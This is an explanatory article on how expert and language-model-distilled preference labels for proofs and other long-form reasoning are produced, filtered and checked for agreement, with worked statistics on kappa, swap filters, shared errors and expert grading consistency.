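# Expert and Distilled Preference Labels for Evaluating Long-Form Reasoning: Reliability and Cost

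## What expert and distilled labels are and how their agreement is measured

A preference label records which of two texts answering the same question is better, or that they tie. Researchers use these labels to compare and train language models. Long-form reasoning is text made of many connected steps, such as a proof, a research report, a legal memo or a model's own reasoning trace. An expert label for such text comes from a person trained in the subject, who either states a preference between two texts or judges whether a single text is correct. A distilled label comes from a strong language model, called the teacher judge, and replaces the human label, usually so that someone can train or test a smaller model with it. Experts are slow and expensive, while a label from a model costs cents.

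Suppose we have two proofs of the same statement about a graph G and its dual. When G is drawn on paper without crossing lines, the dual has a vertex for every region of the drawing and, for every line of G, an edge joining the regions on either side. One proof is fluent and neatly divided into lemmas but never assumes that G is connected (all in one piece). The other is clumsy but states the assumption. The omission matters because two separate triangles have six corners in total, but taking the dual twice gives a graph with only five.

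In this invented example, an expert would label the clumsy proof as better, while a teacher judge might well choose the fluent one. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that compares model graders with human experts on university-level proofs, reports a real disagreement of this kind. An expert gave 0.5 out of 1 to proofs that left out connectivity, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, gave one flawed proof 0.9 and praised its structure.

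### Why long answers need labels at all

When a problem has a numerical answer, a program can check it against an answer key, but this doesn't show much about the quality of the argument. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) manually checked model solutions that ended in the correct answer and found flawed steps in a substantial share of them, more often on harder problems. A training signal that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one can't distinguish a careful solution from one that reached the right answer by luck.

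Many questions have no answer key, so someone has to read the response to judge its quality. A research report, for example, can be good in several incompatible ways. In law, the result in court is not a reliable measure of a brief's quality. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that strong briefs lose on bad facts and weak ones win when the law is clearly on their side.

Studies differ in what they ask experts to record. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of graded model-written proofs, judges saw the problem, an anonymised proof and a reference solution where one existed. They marked the proof correct or incorrect and explained why. They could flag a verdict as uncertain, or abstain if the proof was outside their competence or too convoluted. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts read three research reports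 on one question and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set of medals gave three pairwise labels. Models can also influence expert labels. Partway through grading for *The Open Proof Corpus*, judges began to see a model-written summary of possible issues, without a verdict. *The Open Proof Corpus* compares human–model agreement before and after this change to check whether the summaries swayed the judges.

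### How a distilled label comes about

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, describe one pipeline from start to finish. They wanted a small model that could distinguish good reasoning traces from bad ones, so they used open models from three families to generate several traces for each of 64,000 mathematics and science problems. They discarded every trace with a wrong final answer because, in early trials, the judge had difficulty comparing an argument that was sound until a late error with a sloppy one that happened to reach the right answer.

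The prompt contains the question, the two traces under the neutral names Trace 1 and Trace 2, and a list of what to reward and penalise. Because the traces are long and digress, a language model first arranges the steps of each trace in a diagram that links every step to the earlier one it continues. The teacher judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, compares summaries of the two diagrams for overall organisation, and compares the text of the two main lines of argument for the quality of individual steps. It makes each comparison twice, once for efficiency and once for effectiveness. A fifth prompt combines the four results into an overall preference.

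The contents of a prompt can determine the label a model gives. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), the model o3 graded one proof of a Putnam competition problem twice. It gave the proof 7 points when the prompt had no reference solution or marking scheme, but when both were included it found a fatal gap and gave 1 point.

The verdict itself is short: a paragraph of reasons, then exactly one of "Trace 1", "Trace 2" or "Tie".

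The judge then compares the same two texts in the opposite order, because language models often favour whichever text is in a particular position. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) shows GPT-4 preferring one answer when it came first and the other after the swap. Their remedy, the swap-consistency filter, was to ask in both orders and count a win only if the same answer won both times. A pair that fails the filter is usually counted as a tie in an evaluation and discarded from a training set.

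Zhang, Li and colleagues also repeated the comparison three times in each order and kept only pairs with consistent, untied verdicts. This is a consensus filter, which keeps an item only if repeated judgments, several models or two labelling methods agree on it. The yield, or share of items kept, was roughly four in five here, with 103,000 of the about 130,000 compared pairs left for training.

The last step turns the labels into a reward model, a model that scores texts nobody has labelled. Zhang, Li and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, and replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number r. The labels say nothing about what r should be for any one text. They only say which text of a pair should score higher, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, makes the link:

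P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two texts with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring text a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score does not change these chances. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

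The formula also shows how a wrong label affects training. Suppose the model already scores the better proof 2 points higher. A correct label then gives a loss of 0.13 and pushes the scores only slightly. A label naming the worse proof gives a loss of 2.13 and pushes them about seven times as hard in the other direction. The loss is the same whether a label that contradicts the model is mistaken or instructive. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that preference data are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

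### What it means for judgments to agree

"Consensus" covers at least three procedures, and they guard against different things.

Sampling the same model repeatedly evens out random variation in its grades but does little about a mistake it makes every time. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that applies Hall's theorem, a result about matching, to a graph whose definition makes no sense. An ordinary model grader awarded credit item by item from the marking scheme and ignored that the whole proof depended on the broken definition. Its repeated samples clustered around the same generous grade, so taking a majority could not help. This is called a shared error, where several judgments contain the same mistake on the same item and their agreement hides it.

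Asking several models protects against any one model's quirks, provided their quirks differ. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) tests juries drawn from ten language models. Some juries average the scores of the best few models, and others weight all ten by how well each tracked human scores on earlier data. Unlike a consensus filter, which drops disputed items, averaging keeps every item but hides the disagreement. The models may well share preferences, though. *LitReview Arena* (2026) found that two models judging literature reviews agreed with each other even on qualities where both diverged from experts, and attributed this to preferences common among AI judges, such as a liking for surface polish.

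Comparing two labelling methods is in principle the most promising of the three, because the methods can fail for different reasons. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues needed to find the first error in each solution to build a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. One method had a language model read the steps and judge them. The other, Monte Carlo estimation, had a model finish the solution eight times from each step and marked the step wrong if no attempt reached the known answer. Monte Carlo estimation errs when the model reaches the answer despite a bad step or fails to reach it after a good one, and neither has much to do with how persuasive the step sounds to a reader. They kept a solution only if both methods put the error in the same place, which left about 40% of the data.

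A person can supply the second method. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each task, and rules or a model scored the answers. A human then checked each resulting pair and kept it only if the human preference matched the automatic one. This check is useful, but the person and the scoring model used the same rubric, so an omission in it could cause errors in both judgments. Also, because pairs with mismatched preferences were removed, the complete agreement in the finished dataset is not evidence that the automatic scores were good.

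### Four ways to count agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. Its meaning depends on how many labels they can choose from, because two labellers guessing at random agree half the time if they must pick a winner and a third of the time if they can also choose "tie".

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

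Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each labeller assigned verdicts at random in their own usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. If two graders mark 100 proofs and agree on 80, p_o is 0.8.

| | Each says "correct" for 50 proofs | Each says "correct" for 90 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "correct" | 40 | 80 |
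| Both say "incorrect" | 40 | 0 |
| They differ | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement p_o | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement p_e | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| κ | 0.60 | −0.11 |

With evenly split verdicts, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 and kappa is 0.6. If both graders say "correct" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and kappa falls slightly below zero. That low value is fair, because the two graders in the right-hand column of the table each rejected ten proofs, but never the same one. If the purpose of grading is to catch bad proofs, neither grader's rejections are supported by the other's, and the 80% agreement figure doesn't reflect this. The example also shows that kappa is hard to interpret without knowing how often each verdict occurs.

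Kendall's tau compares two rankings. Take every pair of ranked things and count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and those they put in opposite orders (D). With n things and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's tau runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. The variant τ_b adjusts the denominator for ties. When few systems are ranked, a single pair can change tau noticeably. Nine systems form only 36 pairs, so each pair that changes order moves tau by almost 0.06. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, note that a tau of 0.89 and one of 0.67 differ by four pairs in their nine-system comparison.

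Rank and correlation measures miss some disagreements that lower kappa. If a grader gives every proof exactly one point more than the expert does, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never agree on a grade. For this reason, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first screened 54 model judges by their correlation with human scores, then tested the 36 that passed using kappa.

Checks of filtered labels often report accuracy with ties left out. Zhang, Li and colleagues gave a sample of their pairs to experts and to other models, and counted matches only among the pairs where the new labeller chose a winner. This measure is reasonable when ties mean "no real difference", but it can overstate agreement. Suppose an expert looks at 100 distilled labels, calls 30 of the pairs ties and agrees with the label on 63 of the other 70. Accuracy without ties is 90%, although the expert endorsed only 63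 of the 100 labels. The 30 tied pairs would still go into training as if each had a clear winner, so the number of ties should be reported alongside the accuracy.

### Reliability and validity

A label is reliable if repeating the comparison on another day, with the responses shown in the opposite order, or with another competent labeller would give the same result. It is valid if it tracks the quality it is meant to measure. A label can be reliable without being valid, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read three kilos too high.

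Swap and repetition filters test reliability. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that example judgments in the prompt made GPT-4 more consistent, but cautioned that high consistency may not imply high accuracy. Han and Kim had five models judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Claude Opus 5.5, the judge least affected by order, gave order-consistent verdicts 89% of the time, and its kappa with the users' votes was 0.20. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was somewhat more sensitive to order but agreed more with the voters, with a kappa of 0.30. Han and Kim add that agreement with voters does not make a verdict more correct, since each comparison carries only one user's vote.

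A reward model's test score has the same problem. The model that Zhang, Li and colleagues trained reached 88.6% accuracy on held-out pairs, but the same pipeline had labeled both those pairs and the training pairs, so the score measures how well the model learned to reproduce the pipeline's labels.

Yang and colleagues observe that human raters, too, can agree closely because they all respond to the same surface cues, and this applies to experts as well. There is no truth to consult that is independent of every method of judging, so validity has to be tested indirectly. One way is to compare judgments with an outside criterion such as an exam mark, which fails for legal briefs for the reason given above. Another is to have raters judge answers written to differ in quality. For each of 30 legal tasks, Yang and colleagues prompted one model to write answers at three intended quality levels,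 then tested whether lawyers' judgments recovered the intended order. The test is clean but narrow, because it covers only the kinds of quality difference that the prompts managed to produce.

A judge can notice an error and still have low validity. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares model and expert grades on students' solutions, includes cases where the model identified the student's key error but still gave too many points. The expert required solutions to reach certain milestones, while the model gave credit for a plausible approach. Repeating the grading would presumably have produced the same leniency.

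### Single items and whole systems

Agreement also depends on what one compares. Item-level agreement measures whether two labellers give the same label to the same pair of texts. System-level agreement measures whether their rankings of whole systems match after each labeller's judgments are averaged over many questions. Hwang and colleagues draw this distinction and report both. The distinction is easy to miss in other work because tau can be computed at either level. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), for instance, computes tau separately for each question, over the competing answers.

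Averaging over many questions can show which system is better even when the judge makes random mistakes. Suppose system A gives the better answer on 60% of questions, and a judge picks the better answer 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to which system wrote the answer. The judge will prefer A in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of comparisons, so A's lead shrinks but remains. A smaller lead takes more questions to detect. With a flawless labeller, A's lead clears the usual 95% margin of error after about 90 questions, while with this judge it takes about 600.

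Averaging over more questions does not remove a judge's bias. Suppose another judge favors B's formatting, so it picks correctly 90% of the time when B is better but only 60% of the time when A is better. If A is better on 60% of questions, this judge is right 72% of the time overall, which is more accurate than the first judge. But it picks A in only 40% of comparisons, so it wrongly ranks B above A, and adding more questions does not correct the ranking.

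Someone running a leaderboard therefore needs system-level agreement and can tolerate many wrong verdicts if they don't favour any system, whereas someone training a reward model needs the individual labels to be right. This is because each label enters the Bradley–Terry loss separately, as a verdict on two particular texts. Random errors make learning slower and noisier, and a consistent bias becomes part of what the model learns to reward. The same judge can look excellent for ranking systems and doubtful for labelling training data. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked the nine systems almost as the voters did, with a tau of 0.89, but its kappa with the same voters on single comparisons was 0.27. Some of that gap must come from the voters, whose individual choices are also noisy.

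## The arithmetic of filtering

A filter helps if it discards a larger share of the wrong labels than of the right ones. Whether it does depends on how a judge's mistakes are related. A few simple models with invented numbers illustrate this. In each model, one text in every pair is better, the judge must pick a winner, and the texts appear in random order.

### Two independent votes

Suppose a judge names the better text with probability p, and a second verdict on the same pair is a fresh draw with the same p. Both verdicts are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². Otherwise they differ and the filter drops the pair. So

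yield = p² + (1 − p)²

accuracy of kept labels = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

With p = 0.8, the judge is right twice on 64 pairs out of 100, wrong twice on 4 and split on 32. The filter keeps the 68 pairs on which the two judgments agree, and 94% of their labels are correct. Discarding about a third of the pairs cuts the error rate from 20% to 6%, which is worthwhile when comparisons cost cents. Filtering helps less with a weaker judge. With p = 0.6, it keeps 52% of pairs and raises accuracy only to 69%.

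The idea is old. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of independent voters, each more often right than wrong, grows more reliable as voters join and approaches certainty in the limit. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, examines a related formula of Condorcet's. If h voters choose one answer and k choose the other, the majority is right with probability

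p^(h−k) / (p^(h−k) + (1 − p)^(h−k))

The two-vote filter is the case h − k = 2. Only the margin matters, so a jury split 507 to 493 is better evidence than a unanimous jury of twelve. Requiring unanimity therefore seems wasteful. With five independent votes at p = 0.8, a unanimity rule keeps 33% of pairs at 99.9% accuracy, while a rule that allows one dissenter keeps 74% at 99.1%.

List adds that the formula assumes both answers are equally likely beforehand. Random ordering guarantees this for pairs, but not when a judge marks single proofs as correct or incorrect. Suppose only one proof in ten is correct and the judge is right 80% of the time on both correct and incorrect proofs. A proof judged "correct" twice is then only 64% likely to be correct, while one judged "incorrect" twice is 99% likely to be incorrect. The kept labels are still 94% accurate overall, so overall accuracy alone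 would not reveal how unreliable the "correct" labels are.

The assumption that errors are independent is much harder to defend. The Stanford entry points out that voters who never communicate can still make correlated mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and circumstances. Two calls to the same model share the text, the prompt and all of the model's parameters, and the second call mostly returns the same answer, whether right or wrong. If a judge were right 80% of the time and its errors were independent, asking it twice would produce different verdicts on about a third of pairs. But in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), single runs matched the judge's own majority verdict on more than nine items in ten for every judge listed.

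### Swapping the order

A swap filter works differently, because it changes something between the two verdicts. Suppose a judge picks whichever text comes first on 30% of pairs. On the other 70% it judges content, and it is right 85% of the time. When order decides, the label is right half the time by luck, so accuracy in a single order is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 74.5%

Swapping the order of the two texts flips every order-driven verdict to the other text, so the filter drops those pairs. If the content-driven verdicts stay the same, the filter keeps 70% of pairs, with 85% accuracy on the pairs it keeps.

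Out of 1,000 pairs, the judge originally mislabelled 255, of which 150 were order errors and 105 were content errors. The filter removes all the order errors, along with 150 labels that were right by luck, but none of the content errors, whose share of the wrong labels rises from 41% to 100%. If the content errors come from a bias toward longer text, they survive because swapping the order doesn't change which text is longer, and all the remaining errors favour the longer text.

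The assumption that order decides some verdicts outright is crude but has some support. In *BayesJudge* (2026), 87% of Claude Haiku 4.5's order-affected verdicts on summaries went to the second text. The arithmetic is the same whichever position the judge favours. The assumption that content verdicts stay the same when the order is swapped matters more. If the judge instead decided afresh each time, with an 85% chance of being right, the filter would keep 52% of pairs at 97% accuracy, because it would also catch content errors. Judges repeat their own verdicts closely, so 85% is the safer accuracy to plan with.

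*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that other biases remain once position bias is gone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a preference for longer answers as a separate problem, and suggests either telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length or cutting answers to a fixed length. Only the instruction is much use for long-form reasoning, because a truncated proof is incomplete.

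### Errors that every vote shares

Now suppose that 10% of pairs contain a trap that catches the judge every time, such as a fluent proof with a missing assumption. Accuracy on a single vote is still 80%, so on the other 90% of pairs the judge must be right with probability 0.8 / 0.9, or eight times in nine. On those pairs its errors are independent. For n unanimous votes,

accuracy = 0.9 × (8/9)ⁿ / (0.9 × (8/9)ⁿ + 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ)

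| Votes that must agree | Yield, all errors independent | Accuracy | Yield, 10% shared errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 68% | 94.1% | 82% | 86.5% |
| 3 | 52% | 98.5% | 73% | 86.2% |
| 5 | 33% | 99.9% | 60% | 83.3% |
| 7 | 21% | 99.99% | 49% | 79.8% |

When the votes share errors, a second vote improves the kept labels, but each later vote makes them worse. By the seventh vote, the kept labels are slightly worse than unfiltered labels.

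Requiring more votes to agree makes the remaining labels more accurate when wrong labels drop out faster than right ones. Here, two votes already remove nearly all the independent errors, leaving about 71 right labels and 11 wrong ones from every 100 pairs. Ten of the 11 are shared errors, which no further vote can remove. Each extra vote does remove about a ninth of the remaining correct labels, because the judge occasionally errs on an ordinary pair and breaks the unanimity. After five votes 50 right labels remain, and after seven only 39, alongside the same ten shared errors.

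In this model, if one of five verdicts differs from the rest, the pair can't be a trap, and the majority label is right 99.8% of the time, compared with 83% when all five agree. Anyone who already has five votes per pair would do better to keep every pair and use the majority label, which gives 89% accuracy.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses a similar effect in police line-ups. Suppose one line-up in 10,000 is so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not the suspect is guilty. Ten unanimous identifications are then weaker evidence of guilt than three, because a long unanimous run makes a faulty line-up the more likely explanation. The paper relates this to a rule of ancient Jewish law under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, had to acquit a defendant if all the judges found him guilty.

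The decline in the table depends on the judge having the same chance of a slip on every ordinary pair. Suppose instead that out of 100 pairs the judge is always right on 70, always wrong on 10, and guesses on 20. Accuracy on one vote is again 80%. Keeping only pairs with unanimous votes raises accuracy to 83% with two votes and 87% with five, because extra votes remove guessed pairs while keeping all 70 easy ones. But accuracy can never pass 87.5%, which is 70 right labels against 10 wrong ones. So I don't expect extra votes to do harm in every dataset, but the ceiling exists whenever all the votes make the same error on some pairs.

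Real panels appear to hit that ceiling. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority answer over all items was right only 72% of the time.

Later work on juries found the same limit. Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's independence assumption fails in arguably every courtroom and in many expert panels. According to the Stanford entry, even with unlimited jurors, a majority verdict is only as reliable as the evidence they see. Unlike a criminal trial, a proof contains everything needed to settle the question, but its presentation can still mislead every reader in the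 same way.

### Reading the yield

For two votes, a simple identity covers all these cases. Let Y be the yield and p the average accuracy of a single verdict. On every split pair exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so split pairs contribute (1 − Y)/2 to p. The rest of p comes from pairs on which both verdicts are right. Dividing that remainder by the yield gives

accuracy of kept labels = (p − (1 − Y)/2) / Y = 1/2 + (2p − 1) / (2Y)

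This formula does not assume independence. With p = 0.8, it gives 94% at a yield of 68% and 86.5% at a yield of 82%. For the position-biased judge, p = 0.745 and Y = 0.7 give 85%, as before.

For a judge of given accuracy, a higher yield means the kept labels are less accurate. If a judge that is 80% accurate passes the swap test on 95% of pairs, the kept labels are only 82% accurate, because the filter removes too few pairs to improve accuracy much. A high yield is reassuring only if separate evidence shows that the judge is accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that agreement predicted correctness only weakly and was least informative for the most consistent frontier model.

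The yield alone doesn't show how accurate the kept labels are. A judge that is right 90% of the time with independent errors has a yield of 82%, and 98.8% of its kept labels are correct. The 80% judge with shared errors has almost the same yield, but only 86.5% of its kept labels are correct. Someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell which judge produced them.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows a related problem with a standard reliability coefficient, which depended mostly on the answers being marked rather than on the judge's errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists, and the coefficient was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free marks on the same answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient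 from 0.01 to 0.68.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a well-known method for estimating accuracy from votes alone. It was used to estimate how often different observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody had the true answers. The procedure starts with a guess at the true answers, uses it to estimate each observer's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle. This is better than counting votes when some observers are more careful than others.

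The standard version assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, observers err independently. The judge with shared errors gives two verdicts that agree on 82% of pairs. Under the independence assumption, solving p² + (1 − p)² = 0.82 gives p ≈ 0.9, ten points above the judge's true accuracy. More votes would reveal an excess of unanimous pairs, but not which of the unanimous labels are wrong. Kohli found that Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. An audit, in which experts check a sample of the labels, adds information that the votes don't contain.

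### Easier pairs survive

Most of the models so far have used the same difficulty for every ordinary pair. Suppose instead that the judge is right 95% of the time on half the pairs and 65% of the time on the other half, and that repeated verdicts on a given pair are independent. Average accuracy is still 80%. Keeping only pairs on which two votes agree retains 90.5% of the easy pairs but only 54.5% of the hard ones. The overall yield is 72.5%, and the kept labels are 91% accurate, compared with 94% for pairs of uniform difficulty.

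After filtering, 62% of the kept pairs are easy and 83% of the discarded pairs are hard. If the judge labelled every pair again from scratch, it would be right on 84% of the kept pairs and 70% of the discarded ones. An audit would find that 91% of the kept labels are correct. That figure is accurate for the kept dataset, but it overstates how well the judge would do on the next unfiltered batch, and by more if the batch were hard proofs.

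In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) report results for a consistency filter applied to models' answers to financial questions in varied wordings. The filter kept 89.7% of items and cut the error rate by about a third, but the kept items still contained 60% of all errors. Based on their counts, about 6% of the kept answers were wrong, compared with about 34% of the discarded ones.

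Selection also affects human labels. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, assume that annotators always agree on easy items and label hard ones by coin toss. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items and agree on 900. The 100 disagreements must all be hard items. Since coin-toss labels match as often as they differ, about 100 of the agreed items should be hard too. That is 11% of the agreed set, though with chance variation it could be as high as 13.8%. Requiring a third annotator to agree lowers that upper figure to 7.7%.

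They recommend testing on the agreed items, because nobody knows the right label for the others. This makes sense for a clean comparison of two methods. In long-form reasoning, however, the pairs that cause disagreement may be the ones that most need a careful judge, such as two plausible proofs, one of which has a subtle gap. A benchmark without these pairs would be a poor test of whether a judge can find the gap.

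### When experts make mistakes too

An audit compares the judge with experts, who also err. Let an expert be right with probability e and the judge with probability a, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ea + (1 − e)(1 − a)

Two experts who are each right 85% of the time agree on 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 74.5% of pairs. A judge that is right 95% of the time agrees with either expert on 0.8075 + 0.0075 = 81.5%. Even a perfect judge would reach only 85%, because it would disagree with the expert whenever the expert was wrong. With evenly balanced labels, kappa is 0.49 between the two experts and 0.63 between an expert and the 95% judge.

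So an agreement of 81.5% does not mean that the judge is wrong on 18.5% of pairs. A model can also agree with experts more closely than they agree with each other, although people often treat agreement between experts as a ceiling. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two noisy annotators and trained a simple model on their labels. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's average kappa with them was about 0.35, because the model had learned the pattern behind the labels without copying the noise. This advantage can disappear when the model lacks information that the annotators use.

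If errors are independent, one can calculate accuracy from agreement rates. If two equally accurate experts agree on 74.5% of pairs, each has accuracy e = 0.85, and a judge that agrees with each of them on 81.5% has accuracy a = (0.815 − 0.15) / 0.7 = 0.95. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes a similar correction for synthetic reference labels and states that it assumes independence. Using several experts also helps, because the majority of three such experts is right 94% of the time if their errors are independent. The judge would agree with that majority on about 90% of pairs.

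But shared errors undermine this inference too. Suppose a judge is right on only 75% of pairs and makes the same mistake as the expert on 10.75% of them, perhaps because both favor confident prose. It also agrees with the expert on 81.5% of pairs, so that agreement rate is compatible with a judge much better than the expert or one clearly worse. In medicine, *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* found that unreliable expert readings make a test look less accurate than it is, while *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* warns that strongly correlated errors can make it look more accurate.

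*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against pooled human labels as a lower bound on true accuracy. In the independent model above, this bound holds whenever the judge and the expert both do better than chance. It fails for the 75% judge, which agrees with the expert more often than it is correct. Concluding from agreement figures that a model has overtaken the experts requires some reason to think that the two make mistakes on different pairs, such as an independent check of the cases where both gave the same label.

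These formulas also assume that one label is correct. That is reasonable for a proof, but two experts who disagree about a research report may want different things from it, and then e is no longer an error rate. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.17 between human readers, against 0.60 between two frontier models, and concludes that no judge can be validated against human labels that agree so little. It proposes using fewer labels, with checkable definitions, and requiring a minimum level of human agreement before scoring any judge.

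## How often experts agree when grading the same proofs

Experts should agree more about proofs than about most other long texts, because a proof either establishes its claim or doesn't. Grading proofs still takes some judgment, mainly because the grader has to decide whether the writer has justified each claim in enough detail, according to Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. One mathematician may fill a gap without noticing it, while another sees it as the hard part of the problem.

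### Correct or incorrect

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, thirteen judges spent four weeks grading 5,062 proofs written by six language models. Every judge had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, or had reached the final stages of their country's selection for it.

The judges were instructed to pass a proof if it would have earned at least 5 of the 7 points in a competition, and to fail it otherwise. A proof could still pass with a small calculation error or a missed case that was easy to settle. It would fail for calling a difficult step trivial, leaving out heavy algebra, generalising from a pattern without proof, or citing a theorem that nobody could quickly find online. The judges helped write these rules during a pilot in which four of them graded about 300 proofs.

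About a tenth of the project's proofs were graded by two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them, with a margin of error of 2.6 points. If 43% of these proofs were correct, as in the full corpus, that agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.80.

A coordinator looked into the disagreements and found that in most cases a judge had overlooked an error. The rest came from misunderstandings or ambiguous instructions. This supports the view that proofs have an objective standard, since a dispute about an overlooked error should end once someone points out the error. It also means that clearer instructions can't raise agreement much.

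*The Open Proof Corpus* estimates each judge's error rate at 5% by solving (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, where 0.904 is the rate at which two judges agree. This assumes that their errors are independent. Without that assumption, 5% is close to the minimum. The judges split on 9.6% of proofs, and one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 4.8%. If both also missed the same flaw in another 5% of proofs, each would be wrong almost 10% of the time, and agreement would still be 90.4%.

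Two features of the procedure may have raised agreement. First, judges could abstain, which may have removed some of the hardest cases from the count, though they flagged fewer than 3% of the graded proofs as uncertain. Second, the judges saw lists of possible issues written by OpenAI's model o4-mini, which may have made their verdicts more alike. The judges said the lists made them faster and better at finding errors. Their agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts did not change significantly once the lists appeared, so there is no sign that they simply adopted the model's opinion. However, judges who read the same list of suspected gaps are less independent than judges who read only the proof, and they may all check less carefully for problems that aren't on the list.

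### Marks out of seven

Olympiads usually grade solutions from 0 to 7 points. Luong and colleagues prefer this scale for proofs because it reduces the effect of subjective differences between graders. Two graders who disagree about a small gap in a proof end up a point apart, whereas with pass/fail grading one might pass the proof and the other fail it. They add that olympiad scores are typically quite consistent across graders, since most solutions earn either 5–7 points or 0–2, but they give no figure for this agreement.

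*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* reports expert agreement on Trojan-Bench, a benchmark of 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers started from correct reference solutions, chose target grades at random, and planted errors that would lower each solution to its target grade under a marking scheme. The 71 errors included 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems and 12 conceptual errors such as a wrong construction. Two experts separately graded all 48 solutions, with the marking scheme and reference solution on the screen, then discussed their differences and settled on one grade for each.

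The experts gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions. They were within one point of each other on 85% and within two points on 94%. The average difference was 0.62 points, and neither expert was noticeably stricter. Their quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered grades, was 0.76:

κ_w = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O_ij / Σ (i − j)² E_ij

Here O_ij is the share of solutions that get grade i from one expert and grade j from the other, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. Because the formula squares each difference, a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. A few large gaps therefore kept kappa down even though the experts' grades were usually close. The percentages imply that the experts were three or more points apart on only three solutions, but those gaps account for about half of the total squared difference.

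The two sets of grades also had a correlation of 0.89. The experts' average grades were almost equal, so the lower kappa suggests that one expert used a wider range of grades. This is a disagreement about how much to deduct for errors, and it can persist even when both graders find every error.

The same project had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 more flawed solutions, and two experts graded 50 of them. Their grades never differed by more than a point but were identical only 51% of the time. Even with a detailed marking scheme, experts seem to agree exactly on this scale only about half the time, though large disagreements are rare.

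These results are compatible with 90.4% agreement on pass/fail verdicts. With a pass mark of 5, graders who give a 6 and a 7 agree on the verdict, and they disagree only if one grade is below 5 and the other isn't. Because the target grades were random, Trojan-Bench probably also contains more middling proofs than a real competition, and those are the hardest to grade consistently. On the other hand, each planted error is in an otherwise correct reference solution, so a grader who has the original can look for differences between the two. Graders can't do this with a flawed proof that a model wrote from scratch.

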